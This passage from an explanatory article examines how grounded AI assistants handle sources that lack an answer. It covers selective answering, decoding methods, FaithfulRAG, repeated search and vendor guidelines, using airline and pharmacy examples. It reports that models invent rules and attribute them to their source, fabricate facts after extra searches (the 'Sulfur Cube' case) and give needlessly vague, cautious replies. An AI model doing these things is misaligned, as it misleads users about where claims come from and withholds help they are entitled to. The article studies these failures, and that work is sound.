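The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the source is insufficient, but this would block the many right answers that models still give in those cases. Joren and colleagues therefore proposed selective answering, which combines two signals to decide whether to answer.

The first is a label from a small model that judges whether the source is sufficient. The second is the main model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct. That many queries would cost too much with Gemini or GPT, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

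A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the two signals into a score:

Chance of being right = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)

Here σ is the logistic function from the DPO formula, and sufficiency is 1 or 0. The weights a, b and c come from questions with known answers. The system shows the answer if the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and normally raises selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). In this invented example with 100 questions, a = −4.4, b = 5.6 and c = 2.4.

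| Source | Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Sufficient | 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 69% |
| Insufficient | 0.9 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Insufficient | 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 17% |

If the system answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 68%. A threshold of 50% removes only the last row, which leaves 80% coverage and 81% accuracy (65 ÷ 80). To reach the same coverage with confidence alone, the system would have to answer half of the 40 low-confidence questions with no way to tell which half to pick, and its accuracy would be about 74%.

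Blocking every insufficient source raises accuracy to 87% but loses 16 right answers. Thirteen of them are in the third row, where blocking prevents only seven wrong ones. Blocking that row is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good (13 ÷ 7).

Joren and colleagues report that adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Google's Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage. The label did not help Gemma on Musique, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so its confidence alone probably identified most of the errors.

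The method can only show or withhold an answer the model has already written, so it can't turn reply D into reply C by labelling the voltage. Like penalised scoring, it also rewards correct answers wherever they come from. An airline that wants every claim to come from its page would therefore have to use the cruder rule and accept losing some answers.

### Amplifying the source

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens with probabilities. Context-aware decoding changes those probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at each step, once with the source and once with only the question, and amplify the difference:

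New probability ∝ p(with source) × [p(with source) ÷ p(without source)]^α

The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The developer sets α, and a value of 0 changes nothing.

In their example, a document states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, Meta's LLaMA still answers "Two", partly because its training data is out of date. Suppose only two words are possible, with the invented probabilities below and α = 1.

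| Word | With source | Without source | Before scaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.6 | 0.8 |

The method corrects the answer. But if we replace "Two" with "100" and "Three" with "10", the same table describes the airline's misprinted cabin limit. The method then makes the misprint the more likely answer, because the formula doesn't distinguish an updated fact from an error.

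The formula also does little about gaps in the source. If the source has no effect on the next word, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the method changes nothing, so a model that was going to supply 3.7 volts from memory would still do so.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages in which the right answer had been replaced with another name, and counted the replacement as correct. LLaMA 30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Newer models already follow such passages more often, so their scores have less room to rise. In *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), Lee, Park and Lim retested the method on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the first column of scores, repeating a false passage again counts as correct.

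| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Normal decoding | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding got wrong 7.1% of the questions that normal decoding answered correctly. At double strength, the average score on these passages fell by 7.7 points.

Lee and colleagues' factorized contrastive decoding avoids this loss by making two comparisons. The first replaces the passage with an unrelated one. The second keeps the passage but instructs the model to ignore it rather than use it. The instruction affected the model's predictions much less than the passage did, and it mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory. The method can therefore strongly amplify the instruction's effect without disturbing many ordinary answers.

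Lee and colleagues also tested models on passages that lacked the answer and instructed them to reply "unknown". Their method raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still gave some other reply half the time.

### Letting the user's request decide

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes Intent-Guided Decoding, which can push an answer towards the source or towards the model's memory, depending on what the user asked for. In "strict" mode, the model gets an instruction to follow the passages. In "truth" mode, it gets a warning that they may be misleading and an instruction to give the factually correct answer.

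At each step, the method compares the model's normal prediction with a prediction based on a relevant snippet of the source and another based on memory alone:

New probability ∝ p(normal) × [p(source) ÷ p(memory)]^λ

A positive λ favours the source and a negative one favours memory. For the misprinted page, suppose the three predictions assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1 to "10", and the rest to "100". With λ = 0.5, the probability of "10" rises to about 95%. With λ = −0.5, it falls to about 21%, so "100" becomes the more likely answer.

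The method recalculates λ for every token:

- If the source and memory predictions agree, λ stays at zero.
- If they disagree, the mode sets the starting preference. The method begins with 90% trust in the source in strict mode and 30% in truth mode.
- The preference then shifts towards whichever prediction is more certain.
- λ shrinks if the snippet doesn't support the source's answer, or if three differently worded memory prompts produce different answers.

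A separate check can replace the whole answer with the one from memory. It does this only if the memory prompts produce the same answer and favour it over the source's by at least three to one, and the normal prediction does not favour the source's answer.

The table shows the share of correct answers in truth mode, averaged over three question sets with false passages and three with accurate ones. Both "normal" columns use the prompt that warns about misleading passages.

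| Model | False passages, normal | False passages, guided | No passages, same questions | Accurate passages, normal | Accurate passages, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 17.3% | 65.7% | 70.3% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.0% | 73.9% | 81.8% | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 32.5% | 56.9% | 61.1% | 81.3% | 77.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.4% | 42.6% | 60.3% | 71.9% | 69.1% |

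The warning alone did little to reduce the effect of the false passages. Guided decoding recovered many of the lost answers, but every model did even better with no passages. The method is still useful because false passages aren't identified in advance in a real system.

Whether the gain justifies the loss on accurate passages depends on how often the source is wrong. By these figures, guided decoding gives more correct answers overall once the share of false passages reaches about 5% for Qwen3 32B, or 14% for Llama 3 8B. An airline that checks its baggage page carefully would probably stay below both.

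In strict mode, the method made models follow false passages more closely. Qwen2.5 14B gave the passage's answer to 81.0% of the questions in one altered set, up from 63.0%. The user asked for this behaviour in that mode, and Context-DPO trains the same behaviour into a model permanently.

The method can recover only facts already in the model's memory. The false passages concerned public facts, many of which the models could state unaided. An airline's rules may be missing from that memory or out of date. If the airline really had lowered its limit to 10 Wh, truth mode could replace the new rule with the old one. Jin and colleagues also tested only answerable questions with short answers, so their results don't show how the method handles missing information.

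All of these decoding methods need the probabilities of the possible next tokens, which companies with closed models often don't provide in full. They also need more computation, because the model makes several predictions for every token it writes.

### Comparing source and memory fact by fact

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) object to methods that suppress a model's memory. In *FaithfulRAG*, they sorted errors on altered passages into over-confidence errors, where the model answers from memory instead of the passage, and incorrect-match errors, where it follows the passage but takes the wrong detail from it. On questions from Musique, a decoding method that favours the source cut over-confidence errors from 13.6% to 7.3%, but incorrect-match errors rose from 5.2% to 14.3%.

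Their alternative writes the model's memory out as text and uses it to find the parts of the source that matter:

1. The model lists the kinds of knowledge that the question requires.
2. It writes a short background passage from memory and breaks it into separate facts.
3. The system splits the source into chunks and selects those closest in meaning to the remembered facts.
4. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks and judges whether it is reliable and complete.
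5. If not, the model adds material from the full source. It then reasons step by step to a final answer.

For the power-bank question, the remembered facts would probably include the usual cell voltage and the conversion formula. The page has no text matching either, so a comparison at this level could show what is missing. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this use.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns use altered passages, and the last two use the original ones.

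| Method | Musique, altered | SQuAD, altered | Musique, original | SQuAD, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full source, normal prompt | 67.8% | 69.5% | 84.0% | 95.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 72.6% | 71.2% | 81.9% | 91.1% |
| FaithfulRAG | 79.9% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 96.6% |

FaithfulRAG did better on all four sets, while context-aware decoding again lost accuracy on original passages. The extra reasoning steps seem to matter most. When Zhang and colleagues removed the whole thinking stage and put the selected chunks before the full source, average accuracy across their four main test sets fell by 22 points.

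These scores don't show that FaithfulRAG can recognise a wrong source. The expected answers on the altered passages appear to be the altered facts, since Llama gave only 11% of them without a source. A system that reported the 10 Wh limit would score well on such a test. On a fourth question set, RealtimeQA, which includes some irrelevant passages, FaithfulRAG raised Llama's accuracy from 67.3% to 81.4%. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, however, an existing prompting method did slightly better than FaithfulRAG (86.7% against 84.1%).

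### Searching again

If a source is insufficient, the obvious remedy is to look for more. Thakur and colleagues tested this on their Minecraft questions. An initial search returned five passages, and each model judged whether they were enough. If not, it wrote up to five follow-up questions, which could add up to five more passages. The process could repeat once, for a maximum of 15 passages.

The extra rounds raised accuracy on answerable questions only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 10 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 30 of the 40 configurations.

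| Response to unanswerable questions | One search | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied the premise | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answered anyway | 29.8% | 36.1% |

One question asked for the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the game added after the cut-off date for the search. After a single search, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. After more searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, claimed that this creature was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'", and described three sizes. The Sulfur Cube has twelve archetypes, which depend on the block it absorbs.

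The small gain in accuracy is easier to explain than the fall in abstention. The first search had usually found the relevant passage already, so further searches could add little. A system with a weaker first search might gain more from them.

Several things could have caused the fall in abstention, including the amount of text. For 11 models, Thakur and colleagues also ran a single search that returned ten passages instead of five. Correct abstention fell from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten, and to 44.9% with repeated searches. Extra text therefore seems to explain some of the fall, though repeated searches could supply more than ten passages.

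The follow-up questions may also have retrieved more material that led the models to answer when they should have abstained. In a separate test of single searches with 12 models, rewriting the query and reordering the results by relevance lowered the average rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%, though few of the differences for individual models were significant.

The self-assessment step is another possible cause. Its prompt has the model assess whether the passages are sufficient, but not whether it should answer at all. The final answering step then receives the question and the passages without that assessment. A model could therefore judge its passages insufficient twice and still answer. It also never assesses the passages from the last round.

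The design changes the number of passages, the queries and the self-assessment together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A further experiment could separate them by changing the queries while keeping the number of passages fixed, or by including the self-assessment without adding any text.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or were too vague. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered average abstention on the unanswerable half from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. Abstention among the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

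Xie and colleagues tested repeated searching more directly with OpenAI's o4-mini. As they raised the limit from 0 to 19 searches, the model's accuracy stopped improving at around seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions.

The two studies got different results for the first search, which raised correct abstention on the Minecraft questions, probably because they asked different kinds of questions. A model can tell without reading anything that nobody knows who will be president in 2075, so search results can only distract it. But the wiki's list of horse armor helps it notice that copper is missing. Xie and colleagues likewise found that models abstained more often when the results included evidence that the question had no answer.

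### Judging the source and the memory

To decide when to go beyond a source, a system needs to determine whether the source is sufficient and whether the model's own knowledge can fill the gap. More searching helps only if the system can also identify when to stop.

Automatic sufficiency labels are fairly good, but more reliable for sufficient sources than for insufficient ones. The small model that Joren and colleagues used for selective answering agreed with 88% of their hand-made labels. Its published error rates imply that it wrongly passed about 10 of 53 insufficient sources and wrongly rejected 4 of 62 sufficient ones. Suppose the airline's page is sufficient for 90 of every 100 questions. At those rates, the model would flag about 14 of the 100 as lacking a sufficient source, and about 6 of those flags would be wrong.

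Judging the model's memory is harder, because the main evidence is the model's confidence and consistency. Checking consistency does help. When Jin and colleagues used one memory prompt instead of three, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on false passages fell by 19 points to 54.5%. But a model that learned something false can repeat it however the question is worded. Its answer can also be right in general but wrong in a particular case, as when it answers 100 Wh to all three prompts about an airline that has just changed its limit.

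The power-bank question requires both judgements. A system that fails to detect the missing voltage may invent a rule and attribute it to the page, as in reply E. If a system detects the gap but treats its own figure of 3.7 volts as unreliable, it will leave the passenger without a verdict.

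## What should an assistant say when the source falls short?

An assistant that notices a gap in its source has three main options. Under strict restriction, it uses only the source and reports what it can't answer. With labelled supplementation, it fills the gap from general knowledge and marks what it added. With silent supplementation, it fills the gap without marking what it added.

The power-bank question has low stakes, since at worst the passenger loses a power bank at security. For a high-stakes case, suppose a British pharmacy has an assistant that answers only from the leaflet for a cold remedy. The leaflet warns against taking the remedy with other products that contain paracetamol. An American visitor asks whether it is safe to take Tylenol as well. The leaflet doesn't mention Tylenol, but the answer is no, because Tylenol contains paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen.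 Full doses of both could exceed the daily limit, and an overdose can cause fatal liver damage.

In both cases the source contains the rule, and the missing link is a widely known fact.

| Position | 20,000 mAh power bank | Tylenol with the cold remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict restriction | "You can bring it if it holds 100 Wh or less. The page doesn't explain how to convert mAh." | "Don't take this with other products that contain paracetamol. The leaflet doesn't mention Tylenol." |
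| Labelled supplementation | Reply C: yes, most likely, with the voltage marked as general knowledge | "No. The leaflet warns against other products that contain paracetamol. It doesn't mention Tylenol, but Tylenol contains acetaminophen, which is the same drug (general knowledge, not from the leaflet)." |
| Silent supplementation | Reply D: yes, because it holds 74 Wh | "No. Tylenol contains paracetamol, so you shouldn't take both." |

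### Strict restriction

The best argument for strict restriction is accountability. Users can check every claim against a text that the operator (the business running the assistant) chose and can correct. The operator may also know things the model doesn't. For example, if the airline refused power banks with no watt-hour figure on the label, a correct calculation of 74 Wh could still mislead the passenger.

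The restriction is only a small problem for this passenger, because many power banks have their watt-hours printed on them. "You can bring it if it holds 100 Wh or less" is faithful to the page and leaves the passenger only that number to check. It is more useful than reply A, which states the same rule but doesn't apply it to the passenger's power bank.

The same approach is dangerous in the pharmacy because the visitor, unlike the passenger, doesn't know that a fact is missing. A visitor who follows the strict reply might look for "paracetamol" on the Tylenol box, find "acetaminophen" and conclude that the two medicines are safe to take together. Every claim in the reply is faithful to the leaflet, but the reply omits that these are two names for the same drug, which changes what the visitor should conclude.

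### Labelled supplementation

If the assistant labels what it adds to the source, the user gets a conclusion and knows which step to check. The operator can also tell from a complaint whether the mistake was in its own page or in the model's general knowledge.

The main objection to labelling is that models often fail to identify their own additions, as Ding and colleagues found with summaries. Incomplete labelling may be worse than none, because readers who see a label on one claim will reasonably assume that the rest come from the source. A label such as "general knowledge" also doesn't show how reliable a claim is, since it could apply to the usual voltage of a lithium cell or to a doubtful claim about a drug interaction.

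How sure the assistant should be before it adds something depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If it wrongly warns the visitor against a painkiller, the visitor has to ask a pharmacist or choose another one. If it wrongly says that a painkiller is safe, the visitor could be seriously harmed. Suppose that, under the penalised scoring described earlier, a needless warning loses 1 point and a false reassurance loses 49. The assistant should give a warning if it is more than 50% sure, but a reassurance only if it is more than 98% sure.

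The penalties are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. A pharmacy could reasonably let its assistant add warnings from general knowledge but not reassurances.

### Silent supplementation

Answers are shortest and smoothest when the assistant adds outside facts without labeling them. People do this all the time, and few readers would want a label on the fact that a kilogram is 1,000 grams.

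Users may also prefer answers that depart further from their sources. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people assess four early AI search products. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and responses that seemed more useful tended to have worse citations. Perceived usefulness is a weak guide here, because readers can't tell that a sentence lacks support without opening the citation. The study didn't compare labelled additions with unlabelled ones, so it doesn't show whether labels put users off.

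The objection to silent additions is strongest in products that promise to answer from a source. A passenger who reads reply D may think the airline itself rates a 20,000 mAh power bank at 74 Wh. Readers also couldn't tell a false addition from a true one. If the visitor asked about an obscure brand and the model misremembered its ingredients, "Yes, it contains no paracetamol" would seem to come from the leaflet.

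A workable rule is to label an addition if the answer depends on it and a reasonable reader might want to check it. Under this rule, an assistant would label the 3.7 volts and the two names for paracetamol, but not the conversion of 1,000 mAh to one ampere-hour.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both let a business narrow what its assistant does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. Claude should likewise follow the rule and tell customers that it can't discuss the topic. A source restriction has an equally plausible business reason.

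In a similar example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks a recipe app for sports news. The app's instructions don't forbid the topic, but the model should still decline because answering would go against their spirit. OpenAI recommends that the model explain what the app is for and offer help with cooking.

#### Limits on what a business can restrict

Some of Claude's defaults apply regardless of the operator's instructions. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. When human life is at risk, Claude should at least give basic safety information or refer the user to emergency services.

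Under these defaults, Claude could follow the airline's restriction as long as it told the passenger it couldn't settle the question. The pharmacy case probably falls under the safety exception, because an overdose can kill. Claude should then warn the visitor about Tylenol even though the warning isn't in the leaflet. The constitution doesn't directly cover source restrictions, so whether Claude gives the warning depends on whether it recognises an ordinary question about painkillers as a risk to life.

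OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as "lying by omission". Developers can override this rule only with an explicit instruction. A plain source restriction doesn't include an instruction to hide gaps, so the model should still be open about what the leaflet lacks. It is less clear whether the model should add the fact about acetaminophen, because the developer has explicitly ruled out outside knowledge. OpenAI promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages but doesn't require other companies that build on its models to do the same.

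OpenAI and Anthropic differ more when a developer wants to hide something. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot called Fred to deflect questions about whether it is based on GPT-4. The approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Claude may avoid confirming which model a product uses, but Askell and Carlsmith don't allow it to directly deny being Claude. They also don't let operators stop Claude from telling users what it can't help with.

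#### Vague and partial answers

According to Askell and Carlsmith, an unhelpful answer is never "trivially safe". They criticise "wishy-washy" responses given out of needless caution, and consider it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say where it is falling short instead of implying that it has done its best, though it doesn't have to give its reasons.

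By this standard, reply B ("Please check with the airline before you travel") fails because it doesn't tell the user that the assistant has found a relevant rule. Reply A would also fail if it stopped after the two rules.

OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user shares a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI treats both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen as violations. In the approved reply, the assistant says the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication.

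Asking the user is especially useful under a source restriction, because the assistant is allowed to use what the user tells it. If the passenger reads "74 Wh" off the power bank, the assistant only has to compare it with the limit on the page. This works less well in the pharmacy, where the visitor could report that Tylenol contains acetaminophen, but the assistant would still need outside knowledge to recognise the drug.

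#### Certainty and origin

OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If the power bank does hold 74 Wh, reply D ranks above reply C because its "yes" is unhedged. Both rank above A, which gives no verdict.

The ranking concerns how certain an answer is, not where its facts come from, so it can't settle whether an assistant should mark what it adds to the source. OpenAI cautions that the ranking isn't a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. This rule applies to the voltage, because a passenger who knows it is an assumption can check the label before leaving home.

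#### When the restriction is unclear

Few businesses that write "answer only from this page" will have thought about unit conversions. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a similar ambiguity, in which an operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English and a user then writes in French. Claude should consider whether the operator wanted English specifically or only a formal reply. If the instructions don't make this clear, it might reply formally in both languages.

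An airline that restricts its assistant to the baggage page probably wants to prevent invented rules like the one in reply E. Reply C invents no rule, so it arguably serves the purpose of the restriction even though it breaks the wording. But if the airline's lawyers chose that wording to keep the assistant from judging individual items, reply C would defeat the restriction's purpose. When the operator's and user's goals conflict, Askell and Carlsmith generally favour the operator, unless following its instructions would actively harm users or stop them from getting help they urgently need. The airline can prevent the problem by stating whether its assistant may calculate and use common facts.

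Both documents describe goals, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet them. OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* since the October 2025 edition quoted here. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification is relevant to premise denials, such as the claim that copper horse armor didn't exist in Minecraft.

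### How products set the balance

Companies can also check an answer after the model writes it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service that compares an answer with up to 200 reference texts. The check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every reply. The service returns a score from 0 to 1 that roughly estimates the share of claims the texts support, and it links each supported claim to the relevant passage.

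The service treats each sentence as one claim, and the texts must support all of it. In one of Google's examples, the reference texts are about the film *Titanic*, and the answer is "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The second sentence gets no citation, even though Winslet did star in the film, and the whole answer scores 0.54.

This makes sentence breaks important for labelled additions. "Your power bank holds about 74 Wh, which is under the 100 Wh limit" would probably get no citation, because the page supports only half of it. If the assistant wrote "The limit is 100 Wh. Your power bank holds about 74 Wh", only the first sentence could get a citation. The passenger could then see which fact came from the airline even if the model failed to label the other.

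Such a check partly makes up for models' failure to detect their own additions. However, a missing citation shows only that the texts don't support a sentence, so the true claim about acetaminophen and a false claim about another drug would both appear without one. Developers can also adjust the service's citation threshold, which is 0.6 by default. A higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations.

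The service receives the answer and the reference texts but not the user's question, so it can't measure relevance. An accurate statement about suitcase sizes would score well even as a reply to the passenger asking about a power bank. The AWS filter described earlier has a separate relevance threshold, so a company can block such a reply. But a high grounding threshold might also block reply C. The passenger would then get less than reply A offers, unless the product had a partial answer to fall back on.

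Strict restriction suits NotebookLM because its users choose the files and will often know where else to look. They are also less likely to mistake a summary of a report for a statement of fact. Askell and Carlsmith make the related point that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. They advise more care with subjects such as alternative medicine, where a misunderstanding could do harm. The airline's passengers, by contrast with NotebookLM's users, didn't choose the baggage page and may not know how little it contains.

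When an operator can predict a gap, the best remedy is to add the missing facts to the source. The airline could add the usual cell voltage and the conversion formula, and the pharmacy could add a list of other names for paracetamol. The assistant could then answer fully while using only the source, and the operator would have approved every fact in the answer.

### The elements of a good partial answer

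When the source has a gap that nobody predicted, a good partial answer gives as much of a verdict as the evidence allows, along with the four elements listed below the verdict in the table.

| Element | Power bank | Tylenol |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes, most likely." | "No, don't take both." |
| What the source contains | "The baggage page allows up to 100 Wh in the cabin." | "The leaflet warns against taking this with other products that contain paracetamol." |
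| What it lacks | "It doesn't explain how to convert mAh to Wh." | "It doesn't mention Tylenol." |
| What the assistant added, and on what basis | "Power banks usually have 3.7 V cells, which would make yours about 74 Wh. That is general knowledge, not from the page." | "Tylenol contains acetaminophen, which is the same drug as paracetamol. That is general medical knowledge, not from the leaflet." |
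| Where to look next | "Check the label for a figure in Wh." | "A pharmacist can suggest a painkiller that is safe with this." |

The assistant should give its answer first. OpenAI asks for a direct answer rather than a list of facts, and a passenger in a hurry may not read past the first line.

The assistant should state specifically what is missing and limit that statement to the source. "The leaflet doesn't mention Tylenol" tells the visitor more than "I don't have enough information", and it doesn't imply that the combination is safe just because the leaflet doesn't warn against it. If the assistant has seen only a few retrieved passages, it should say "The passages I found don't mention this", because the full document may well contain the answer, as it did for most of the questions that CustomGPT.ai's product declined after its search returned nothing.

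An added fact should have its own sentence, so that readers and automated checks can separate it from the sourced ones. Stating the basis for the fact is as important as labeling it as added. A passenger who reads "Power banks usually have 3.7 V cells" can see what the estimate assumes and when it might be wrong. OpenAI recommends leaving out details that the model is unsure of and the answer doesn't need.

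The next step should be something the user can act on. When a user asks for a cryptographic hash that the model hasn't memorised, OpenAI recommends acknowledging the uncertainty and giving a command that will calculate the hash. "Check the label for a figure in Wh" is similarly precise, but reply B refers the passenger to the airline without specifying what to ask. Strictly speaking, even advice to check a label is outside knowledge because the baggage page doesn't mention labels, so an operator that wants useful referrals should explicitly allow them in its restriction.

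If the operator forbids added facts, the assistant can leave out that element and make the verdict conditional. It should word the condition so that a user who lacks the missing fact will still make a safe choice. The assistant could tell the visitor, "Don't take Tylenol with this medicine until a pharmacist has checked whether Tylenol contains paracetamol and confirmed that it doesn't. The leaflet warns against taking this medicine with paracetamol but doesn't list the brands that contain it." This reply adds no medical facts to the leaflet and doesn't rely on the visitor knowing that acetaminophen is paracetamol.
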